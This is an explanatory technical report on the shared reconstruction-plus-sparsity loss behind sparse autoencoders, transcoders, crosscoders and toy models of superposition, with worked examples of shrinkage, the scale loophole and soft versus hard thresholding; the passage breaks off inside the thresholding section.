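# The reconstruction-plus-sparsity objective in feature-finding methods and its common failures

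## What are these methods trying to find, and what does their loss function say?

The reconstruction-plus-sparsity objective is a loss function, a number that training reduces. Interpretability researchers use it to break a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can name. The loss is the sum of two terms. The first measures how badly a handful of learned directions reconstruct a piece of the network's activity, and the second penalises the use of those directions. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are small networks that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. They all minimise nearly the same loss and fail in nearly the same ways, so this report treats them together.

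### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the model holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. In some layers, each entry of that vector is the output of a single neuron. Trying to understand a language model by noting what activates each neuron usually fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it fired gives very little information about the text.

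In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a different unit. They treated a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, and a direction can run across many neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction. A good deal of evidence supports the idea that features are directions, but it is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no definition of "feature" they are fully confident in.

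If features are directions, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became active less often, the network represented more of them, using directions that were no longer perpendicular.

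Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active at the same time. For example, five directions of length one can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with each feature's value measured by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have a value of 0.31 although they are inactive, and the two farther ones have a value of −0.81. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes this interference and keeps the true signal. (The toy network does this with a negative bias and a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.) But if two features with one inactive feature between them are both active at strength 1, the inactive one has a value of 0.62 and the active ones have 0.19 each, so no threshold can separate them correctly.

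Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since with five feature directions and two neurons, each neuron has to serve several features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. This reasoning and some failed experiments persuaded them to stop trying to train language models whose neurons each represent one feature, and to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

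### Encoder, decoder, dictionary

These methods try to recover the strengths of perhaps thousands of features from a vector of 512 numbers. A system with more unknowns than equations generally has no unique solution, so the methods rely on the assumption that nearly all of the strengths are zero on any given input. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

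A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximation. It is a network with one hidden layer, and the units of that layer are its latents. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives each latent a pre-activation zᵢ. A ReLU turns this into the latent's activation, fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). Each latent also has a column dᵢ in the decoder, which is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the columns in proportion to the activations:

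ŷ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and ŷ is the reconstruction of the target y. In an SAE the target is the input, while a transcoder or a crosscoder can have a different target. The columns together form the dictionary. A latent is part of the tool used to study the network, whereas a feature, if the hypothesis is right, is part of the network itself. Researchers have to establish case by case whether the two match.

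Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms for the same problem before settling on the SAE for two reasons. First, an SAE can train on billions of examples. Second, they see its weakness as an advantage. A stronger solver might find features that the network itself cannot read, whereas an SAE uses about the same operations as one of the network's own layers.

The rest of this report often uses three measures of a vector's size. For the code f = (3, 0, 4), the L0 norm is the number of nonzero entries, which is 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, but it is commonly called one.) The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 7. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Doubling the vector doubles its L1 and L2 norms but leaves its L0 norm at 2.

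### The loss, term by term

With these pieces the shared loss is

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where the bars stand for the L2 norm and λ is a number that the researcher picks before training.

The first term is the squared length of the residual r = y − ŷ, the part of the target that the dictionary failed to rebuild. Doubling the residual's length makes this term four times as large. The term does not depend on whether the latents mean anything. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in the review *Representation Learning*, point out that an autoencoder with more latents than input dimensions can simply copy its input. For example, if every dimension has two latents, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, the reconstruction is perfect, half of the latents are on at any moment, and the dictionary is just the list of original neurons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to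 Emergence*, notes that one can rotate the axes of a dense code and rebuild the input just as well, so the individual axes need not have any stable meaning. Most rotations would make a sparse code less sparse, which is the main reason to hope that its axes do mean something.

The second term penalises activity. Because a ReLU's output is never negative, the sum of the fᵢ is the L1 norm of the code. It is a proxy for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could halve the penalty and leave ŷ unchanged by halving every activation and doubling every decoder column. Many researchers prevent this by fixing every column at length one instead, which makes the penalty just λ Σᵢ fᵢ. This term alone is minimised when every latent is zero on every input, and the reconstruction is then the constant b.

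The reconstruction term alone permits a dense copy of the input, while the sparsity term alone drives every feature activation to zero. The interesting solutions come from the tradeoff between the two terms, which λ sets.

### A case to work by hand

Suppose the target is y = (4, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the unit vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). With three directions in two dimensions, many codes reconstruct y exactly. One is f = (4, 4, 0), with a total activity of 8. Another is f = (0, 1, 5), because five units of d₃ make (4, 3) and one unit of d₂ supplies the rest. Its total activity is 6, so it has a lower loss than the first code for any λ above zero.

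The main alternative is f = (0, 0, 5), which leaves out d₂ and gives ŷ = (4, 3). Its squared error is 1 and its activity is 5.

| Code f | Squared error | Activity | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 5) | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 24 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 21 |

The exact code with two latents has the lower loss at the small λ, and the cruder code with one latent has the lower loss at the large λ. The switch comes at λ = 1, because the second latent removes one unit of squared error and adds λ to the sparsity penalty. Above λ = 6.2, the empty code, with a loss of 32, has a lower loss than both. (Neither code in the table is exactly the minimum at its λ, since slightly smaller activations would lower the loss a little.) The arithmetic is the same whether d₂ stands for a real feature of the network or for noise, so a weak real feature and noise of the same size drop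 out of the code at the same λ.

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by three researchers then at that AI company, tested how much room there is between these extremes, using artificial activation vectors. The researchers drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time, and trained SAEs on the mixtures with many values of λ. The SAEs recovered the true directions when λ lay within a band almost a factor of ten wide. Above that band, latents stopped firing until none were active. Below it, too many latents were active, and an SAE could reconstruct the vectors very well while learning the wrong directions. With a real network, the true directions are unknown, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE has found them. The right λ also rose with the size of the dictionary, so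 one cannot tune the two separately.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates its use on language models by about 25 years. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small patches of a particular orientation and scale. Their cost function added the squared error of the rebuilt image to λ times a penalty on activity. They fitted 192 basis functions, the equivalent of decoder columns, to 16 by 16 pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes, and most of the functions closely resembled the cells' response patterns. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, which gives the L1 norm, and all three gave similar results.

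In statistics, *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso to produce linear regressions that a person could interpret. The lasso minimises the squared prediction error under a cap on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is equivalent to adding λ times that sum to the error. This makes some coefficients exactly zero. In the paper's prostate cancer example, the lasso kept three of eight predictors. It also shrinks the remaining coefficients. In the simplest case, where the predictors are uncorrelated, it moves each of them towards zero by the same amount.

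Olshausen and Field's sparse coding requires a new minimisation for every input. Deep-learning researchers of the 2000s replaced it with a trained encoder that produces the code in one pass, which takes far less computation. When two dictionary directions both resemble the input, the minimisation can keep the better one and set the other to zero, but Bengio and colleagues observe that a one-pass encoder lacks this kind of competition. They also note that few papers on sparse autoencoders at the time used the L1 penalty, although it seemed a natural choice.

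The toy models of 2022 gave interpretability researchers a reason to return to sparse coding. If networks store sparse features in overlapping directions, a method for recovering sparse codes is the obvious tool. Conjecture's report followed within the year, but its results on a small language model differed so much from those on artificial data that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the same loss to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it and then measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. The latents scored better than neurons, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal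 in the last layer. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, in which they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors. The basic method has hardly changed since. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still defines an SAE by an encoder, a decoder and a reconstruction loss with a sparsity constraint.

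Problems with the objective appeared almost as early as its successes; both Conjecture and Bricken et al. found latents that had stopped firing. The objective has five common failures. The penalty on activity makes latents fire too weakly even when they fire on the right inputs, which is called shrinkage. A latent that is wrongly off on an input gets no gradient from that input to correct it. Some latents permanently stop firing on all inputs. The dictionary with the lowest loss can merge, split or misplace the features that researchers are looking for. And when one penalty covers several layers or models, the results can be misleading about which of them a feature belongs to.

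## How do toy models, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders differ within this formula?

These methods share a loss but differ in what x and y are. In a sparse autoencoder, y = x. In a transcoder, x is a component's input and y is its output. In a crosscoder, x and y each consist of several vectors. The sparsity term also varies, and some methods in the family have no L1 penalty. Toy models of superposition are often grouped with these methods, but the standard version has no sparsity penalty at all.

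### The sparse autoencoder in full

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of the 512 neurons in their one-layer model. Let E be the encoder matrix, a its bias, and D the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions dᵢ. Their SAE computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = b + Df

The encoder subtracts the same vector b that the decoder adds, so the latents only have to describe how x differs from b. Training starts with b at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. On toy problems whose data had an offset like b, the SAE did not behave as expected until the researchers used the bias in both the encoder and the decoder.

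They fix every decoder column at length one, so the loss is the squared error plus λ Σᵢ fᵢ, averaged over the data. Their λ has to be converted to match the shared formula, because they average the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector but sum the activations over the latents. Multiplying the whole loss by 512 turns the mean into the squared length ‖x − x̂‖² without moving the minimum, and it multiplies λ by 512 too. A coefficient of 0.001 in their convention is therefore 0.512 in the shared formula. The factor depends on the width of the layer, so anyone who compares values of λ between papers has to check for it.

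In autoencoders with one hidden layer, the encoder is often the transpose of the decoder. Bricken and colleagues kept the two sets of weights separate so that a latent can avoid responding to other features whose directions overlap with its own. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If the first latent's encoder direction were also (1, 0), an input consisting of d₂ alone would give that latent a pre-activation of 0.8, although its own feature is absent. The encoder direction (1, −4/3), whose cosine with d₁ is only 0.6, avoids this because its dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂.

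Trained SAEs tilt their encoders in the same way. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. Their decoder columns were similar, but their encoder directions differed more. Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. We therefore can't reliably infer what a latent adds to the reconstruction from its encoder direction, or what makes it fire from its decoder column.

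### The scale loophole

With a plain L1 penalty and no constraint on the lengths of the decoder columns, shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match lowers the penalty without changing ŷ. With a ReLU, the compensation is exact because ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2. Halving a latent's encoder row and bias therefore halves its activation on every input, and doubling its decoder column dᵢ keeps its contribution to ŷ the same.

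Training can repeat this step without limit. With λ = 1 and a total activity of 5, ten rounds of halving reduce the penalty from 5 to about 0.005. The loss has no minimum under these rules. It can get arbitrarily close to the reconstruction error alone while the same latents fire on the same inputs, so a near-zero penalty in the training log would not show that the code is sparse.

One of the toy networks in Elhage and colleagues' work had the same freedom of scale. It did no harm because no penalty depended on the size of the hidden activations, so Elhage and colleagues just rescaled each hidden unit to a common size before plotting its weights.

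One remedy is to hold every column at length one. Resetting the columns to that length after each training step fits badly with Adam, the usual training algorithm, which sets its steps from running averages of past gradients. The reset undoes any change in the columns' lengths, but the part of the gradient that caused the change stays in Adam's averages. Bricken and colleagues got a small but real reduction in the total loss by removing the part of the gradient parallel to each column before the step.

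The other fix leaves the length of each dᵢ unconstrained and penalizes fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, as in the shared formula. Halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ doesn't change this product. The product is also natural to penalize because it is the length of the vector fᵢdᵢ that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

With a ReLU and one decoder column per latent, constraining columns to unit length and weighting the sparsity penalty by column length have the same minimum. Any dictionary can be converted to a unit-length one with the same reconstruction and the same penalty by dividing each column by its length and multiplying the latent's activations by that length. Training may still proceed differently under the two methods. The weighted penalty is more convenient when a latent has several decoder columns, as in a crosscoder, because the latent may need a long column for one layer and none for another.

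### Transcoders

A transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparse network to imitate the MLP. Here x is the MLP's input, and

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

ŷ = b + Df

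with the loss ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. They describe transcoders as differing from SAEs only in the training objective. Because the target has changed, the encoder directions now belong to the space that the MLP reads from and the decoder columns to the space that it writes to.

Suppose a component computes the absolute value of a number x. An SAE trained on the input can use two latents, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with decoder weights +1 and −1, since the first minus the second is x. A transcoder can use the same two latents with weights +1 and +1, which gives |x|. An SAE trained on the output needs only one latent, |x|, so its dictionary doesn't distinguish positive x from negative x.

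A transcoder's reconstruction term, like an SAE's, does not rule out trivial solutions. An SAE with enough latents can copy its input. If the MLP's neurons are ReLUs, a transcoder with at least as many latents as the MLP has neurons can copy those neurons one by one and reach zero error, but its latents are then the same polysemantic units that the method was meant to replace. The sparsity penalty has to exclude both solutions.

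Dunefsky and colleagues changed the target to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at an output. Suppose latent i belongs to a transcoder in an early layer and latent j, with encoder direction eⱼ, belongs to one in a later layer. Then i directly contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to j's pre-activation. The activation fᵢ depends on the text, but dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once training ends. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection between latents runs through the MLP's neurons and changes with the input.

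Fixed weights can show what a latent responds to before anyone looks at the text that activates it. For one latent in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

Changing the target did not appear to make the latents less interpretable. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, 41 of 50 transcoder latents were judged interpretable, against 38 of 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP's input. That gap is too small to rank the two methods.

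Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, changed the formula further. Their skip transcoder adds a second, dense path from input to output:

ŷ = b + D TopK(Ex + a) + Sx

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, and S is a matrix learned along with the others. S is included because a transcoder without it is a linear map as long as the same k latents stay active, so its output can vary in at most k directions. An MLP's output can vary in many more.

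The loss is the squared error alone. Since k fixes the number of active latents in advance, there is no λ to tune and no sparsity penalty for the scale loophole to reduce. Scaling a latent down can also change which latents are active, because its smaller pre-activation may no longer be among the k largest.

Results on Pythia-160M show the effects of the target and the skip path separately. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. The detection score measures how well a language model can use a written explanation of a latent to pick out the texts that activate it. The other column gives the rise in Pythia's prediction loss when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's.

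| Dictionary | Detection score | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's output | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |

Most of the gain in readability came with the new target, and the gain in accuracy came from the skip path. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the skip transcoder raised the prediction loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE.

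The comparison somewhat favors the skip transcoder, because Sx is neither sparse nor penalized. Any linear part of the MLP's computation can pass through S without appearing in any latent. Paulo and colleagues think this reduces redundancy in what the latents compute, and they leave interpreting S to future research. Until someone interprets it, a count of 32 active latents understates what a reader would have to understand.

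### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so a feature that one layer computes can persist through many later ones. Separate SAEs then find the same feature again at each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third and all three persist. SAEs at every layer would need 13 latents in total to represent them, whereas an ideal crosscoder would need three.

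Let xˡ be the activation vector at layer l. Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eˡ and decoder matrix Dˡ, but they share one code:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡxˡ + a)

x̂ˡ = bˡ + Dˡf

The loss, with λ written out, is

Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖

A crosscoder latent has a single activation and one decoder column per layer. The columns are linked by being active on the same inputs, so they can point in different directions. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even across layers where the columns stayed long. They also normalised each layer's activations before training, because otherwise the layers with the longest activation vectors would dominate the squared error.

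If all the layers' vectors are stacked into one long vector, the error term matches the shared formula exactly. The penalty doesn't, because the length of a stacked column is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths in each layer, while Lindsey and colleagues' penalty uses the plain sum of the lengths. For a latent with a column of length 3 in one layer and 4 in another, the stacked length is 5 and the sum is 7. The two are equal if the latent has a column in only one layer.

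They preferred the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. They report that the stacked length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents in the whole model, but is less suited to finding latents specific to one layer or model.

At an equal total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but at large budgets it needed about twice the training compute to match their loss. A crosscoder's inputs can come from different models as well as different layers. Researchers can run the same text through two models and train one crosscoder on both sets of activations to look for features that only one model has.

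Lindsey and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder. A crosscoder that reads and reconstructs the same single layer is an SAE, and one that reads at one place and reconstructs at another is a transcoder. They also tried a hybrid that reads only the vector before an MLP but reconstructs both that vector and the MLP's output. Comparing the lengths of each latent's two decoder columns revealed three distinct groups of latents: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, and in both. An ordinary transcoder could not have separated these groups because its loss does not measure reconstruction of the vector before the MLP.

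The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the transcoder's target with the crosscoder's many decoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave each latent an encoder at one layer and decoder columns for the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l and yˡ is the output of that layer's MLP, then

fˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₘ Dᵐˡfᵐ

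where m runs from the first layer to l, and Dᵐˡ holds the columns that lead from latents at layer m to the output at layer l. JumpReLU passes a value unchanged above a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The many decoders make the method expensive. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a latent at the first of these has 17 columns. With N latents per layer there are 153N columns in all, against 17N for separate transcoders.

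The error is again a sum over layers, but the penalty is no longer an L1 norm:

λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢˡ‖dᵢˡ‖)

Here ‖dᵢˡ‖ is the length of the vector formed by stacking all the latent's decoder columns, and c is a constant that the researcher chooses. Tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at 1, so doubling the quantity inside the brackets from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the penalty, while doubling it from 3 to 6 raises the penalty by half a percent. For weak latents this works much like an L1 penalty with coefficient λc, and for strong ones it is close to a constant penalty of λ per active latent. Including the decoder length inside the tanh prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging the decoder columns to compensate.

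Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction. With their largest CLT, the altered 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half the test cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

### A general definition

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December of that year, put the whole family under one definition. Leaving out the biases, it is

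f = σ(Ex)

ŷ = Df

and the loss is the average of ‖y − ŷ‖². There is no penalty in it. The sparsity comes from the activation function σ, which gives each latent either its own pre-activation or zero. ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK (which keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch) all have this property. Tang and colleagues list the L1 penalty as one variant of the loss, for use with ReLU.

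The definition suits TopK well, since k alone limits how many latents can be active. It is less natural for ReLU, which sets a latent to zero only when its pre-activation is negative. The copying dictionary with two latents per dimension satisfies the definition with half of its latents active. In an SAE with ReLU latents, the L1 penalty is mainly what makes the code sparse, but the definition treats it as optional.

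A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the case of this formula in which certain blocks of E and D are zero. A skip transcoder fits the formula only if every coordinate of the input counts as a latent that is always on, which is not what people usually mean by a sparse code.

With a common definition, one theorem can cover many methods, and Tang and colleagues use the definition to study whether training finds the right features. However, a result about the squared error alone may not hold for a loss with a penalty. When many codes reconstruct the target perfectly, they all have zero squared error, but their L1 penalties can still differ.

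Tang and colleagues also assume that the input is a matrix times a list of true feature values, that none of these values is negative, and that each is zero on at least a given share of inputs. The first half of the toy model generates data the same way.

### Why toy models are a looser fit

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, x is the list of feature values itself. A matrix W compresses these n values into a shorter list h of m numbers, and the transpose of W expands them again:

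h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In one set of runs with 20 features and five dimensions, Iᵢ was 0.7ⁱ, so an error on the tenth feature counted about 4% as much as the same error on the first.

The standard toy model has no sparsity penalty. Instead, its input data is sparse. Each feature value is zero with a probability set by the experimenter, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The hidden layer is narrower than the input, whereas an SAE's is usually much wider. The toy model applies its ReLU to the output. Without that ReLU, the model shows no superposition and represents only the m most important features, where m is the width of the hidden layer, however sparse the features are.

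The toy model creates superposition, which researchers use SAEs to undo. Its structure is roughly that of an SAE with the two halves in reverse order. It first adds up directions in proportion to feature values, as an SAE's decoder does, and then estimates the feature values from the compressed vector, as an encoder does. If an SAE received h as its input and had Wᵀ as its encoder matrix and b as its encoder bias, its code would be exactly the toy model's output.

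But the two losses measure error in different places, which is why the penalty exists. In the earlier example of five unit directions around a circle, if only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h = d₁ and the true code is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The neighbours d₂ and d₅ lie at equal angles on either side of d₁, and 1.62 units of each also add up to d₁. So the code (0, 1.62, 0, 0, 1.62) reconstructs h just as well.

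The toy model's loss compares the code with the true feature values. With every importance set to 1, the wrong code has an error of about 6.2 and the right one has none. An SAE has no access to the true values, and its reconstruction error is zero for both codes. Only the L1 penalty distinguishes them, at λ for the right code and about 3.24λ for the wrong one. The right code has the lower penalty here, and the case for SAEs depends on this being true most of the time.

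Shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty therefore can't occur in the standard toy model, though its outputs can be too small for another reason. With the same five directions, a bias of −0.31 removes the interference from a single active feature, but it also reduces that feature's own value from 1 to 0.69. (Longer columns could restore the value at full strength, but weaker activations would still come out too small.)

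Elhage and colleagues also report that adding an L1 penalty, λ‖h‖₁, to the toy model's hidden layer eliminates superposition and raises the reconstruction loss. In their interpretation, the penalty removes features below some threshold of importance, especially those that do not line up with a single neuron. A direction of length one has an L1 norm of 1 along a neuron's axis and 1.41 halfway between two axes, so features in shared directions incur a larger penalty. The toy model's penalty acts on the network under study and stops superposition from forming, whereas an SAE's penalty acts on the wide code of a separate tool and helps separate features that are already in superposition.

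The use of squared error also affects what a toy model learns. If the loss measures error only on the feature that is supposed to be present, false readings on the other features aren't penalized, and researchers who tried this packed dozens of features into two dimensions without any ReLU. In another experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons was trained to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. With squared error, it learned half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well by sharing neurons between them.

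Errors of 1 and 0 on two features have a smaller sum of squares (1) than errors of 0.8 on both (1.28). With fourth powers, the even split has the smaller sum (0.82 versus 1). A finding about when superposition appears in a toy model is therefore specific to the kind of error measured as well as the kind of data used.

In a 2022 experiment, Conjecture joined the two halves by testing whether SAEs could recover known directions from artificial mixtures. The mixtures take the place of the toy model's first half, except that no network learned the directions. To make the data more realistic, Conjecture made some features much rarer than others and let certain features tend to occur together.

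For each true direction, the researchers found the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities over all the true directions. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many columns as true directions recovered the directions almost completely. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data but still miss the directions.

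Two things limit the result. The data were constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, and it is in doubt whether real networks have this structure. The score also counts only the columns that best match some true direction, so with eight times as many columns as directions, at least seven in eight columns could be meaningless without lowering the score.

### The methods side by side

In the table, f is the code, b is a constant vector in the output space, and a is the encoder's bias. All six methods use squared error, which the toy model weights by importance.

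| Method | Input | Target | Encoder | Decoder | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Feature values x | The same values | h = Wx, narrower than x | ReLU(Wᵀh + b) | The data; no penalty |
| SAE | Activation vector x | The same vector | ReLU(E(x − b) + a) | b + Df | λ Σᵢ fᵢ, with ‖dᵢ‖ = 1 |
| Transcoder | MLP input x | MLP output | ReLU(Ex + a) | b + Df | λ Σᵢ fᵢ |
| Skip transcoder | MLP input x | MLP output | TopK(Ex + a) | b + Df + Sx | At most k active latents; no penalty |
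| Crosscoder | Vectors xˡ from several layers or models | The same vectors | ReLU(Σₗ Eˡxˡ + a) | bˡ + Dˡf | λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖ |
| CLT | Residual stream xˡ at each layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ) | Σₘ Dᵐˡfᵐ, for m up to l | λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢˡ‖dᵢˡ‖) |

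## Why penalise the sum of activations instead of counting them?

To read a code, a person has to interpret every active latent, so the natural penalty is the L0 norm, which counts them. The L1 norm, which sums their activations, can rank codes differently. A single activation of 10 has a larger L1 norm than nine activations of 1, although it is much easier to read. The original SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders still used L1, because a sum is far easier to minimise than a count.

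### The trouble with counting

Suppose the dictionary is fixed and we want the best reconstruction of one target with k active latents. If we knew which k latents to use, finding their activations would be a routine least-squares problem, but choosing them is hard. Checking every combination of k latents would always find the best set, as *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (2017) notes, but a dictionary of 4,096 latents has 11 billion sets of three and about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. According to *Sparse Approximation is Hard* (2011), it is NP-hard even to guarantee an error within any given factor of the smallest possible error.

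An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes is also NP-hard, even when the dictionary has only as many columns as the data has dimensions.

NP-hardness alone would not rule out gradient descent, which often finds good solutions to problems that are hard in the worst case. The count has a more basic problem. Raising an activation from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the number of active latents, so the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. At an activation of exactly zero it jumps, and has no gradient at all. The L1 penalty, in contrast, has a slope of λ for every active latent, however strong or weak. (Later methods get around the problem with artificial gradients or by fixing the number of active latents in advance.)

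### Why a sum produces exact zeros

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, which makes the function much easier to minimise. For an activation between 0 and 1, the count is 0 if the activation is zero and 1 otherwise. The highest convex function that never exceeds the count on that interval is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which equals the activation itself. This is why mathematicians call the sum (L1) the convex relaxation of the count (L0).

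With a fixed dictionary, the squared error is convex too, so an algorithm can reliably find the code with the lowest L1 loss. This is no longer true when the algorithm must also learn the dictionary.

The earlier example with y = (4, 4) and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) shows why so many activations end up at exactly zero, which convexity doesn't explain. Every exact code has the form (4 − 0.8t, 4 − 0.6t, t), where t can be anything from 0 to 5. The sum of the activations is 8 − 0.4t. This is linear in t, so its minimum is at an end of the range, where an activation reaches zero. Here the minimum is at t = 5, which gives the code (0, 1, 5). Minimising the L2 norm instead gives t = 2.8 and the code (1.76, 2.32, 2.8), in which all three latents are active.

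With two latents, the codes with a given L1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one latent is zero. If the diamond grows until it touches the line of codes that reconstruct the target exactly, it usually touches at a corner. The codes with a given L2 norm form a circle, which has no corners to favour zeros. In higher dimensions, there is always an exact code with the smallest possible sum that has no more active latents than the target has dimensions. For a target with 768 dimensions and 4,096 latents, at least 3,328 latents are off in that code, but up to 768 can still be active, far more than in a code with 40 active latents.

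### Soft and hard thresholding

With a single latent, we can solve both problems by hand. Let d be a decoder column of length one, set b to zero, and let z = d · y be the target's projection onto d. Then

‖y − fd‖² = (f − z)² + a constant

With the L1 penalty, we minimise (f − z)² + λf over f ≥ 0. The derivative is 2(f − z) + λ, which is zero at f = z − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best choice is f = 0. The solution is therefore f = max(0, z − λ/2), known as soft thresholding.

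With a fixed penalty of λ for being active, the best value of f is either z or 0. Setting f = z removes the error but adds λ, while f = 0 leaves an error of z². The best rule is therefore hard thresholding, which sets f = z when z is above √λ and f = 0 otherwise.

At λ = 4 both thresholds are 2, which makes the two rules easy to compare.

| Projection z | Activation with L1 | Activation with a count |
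|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

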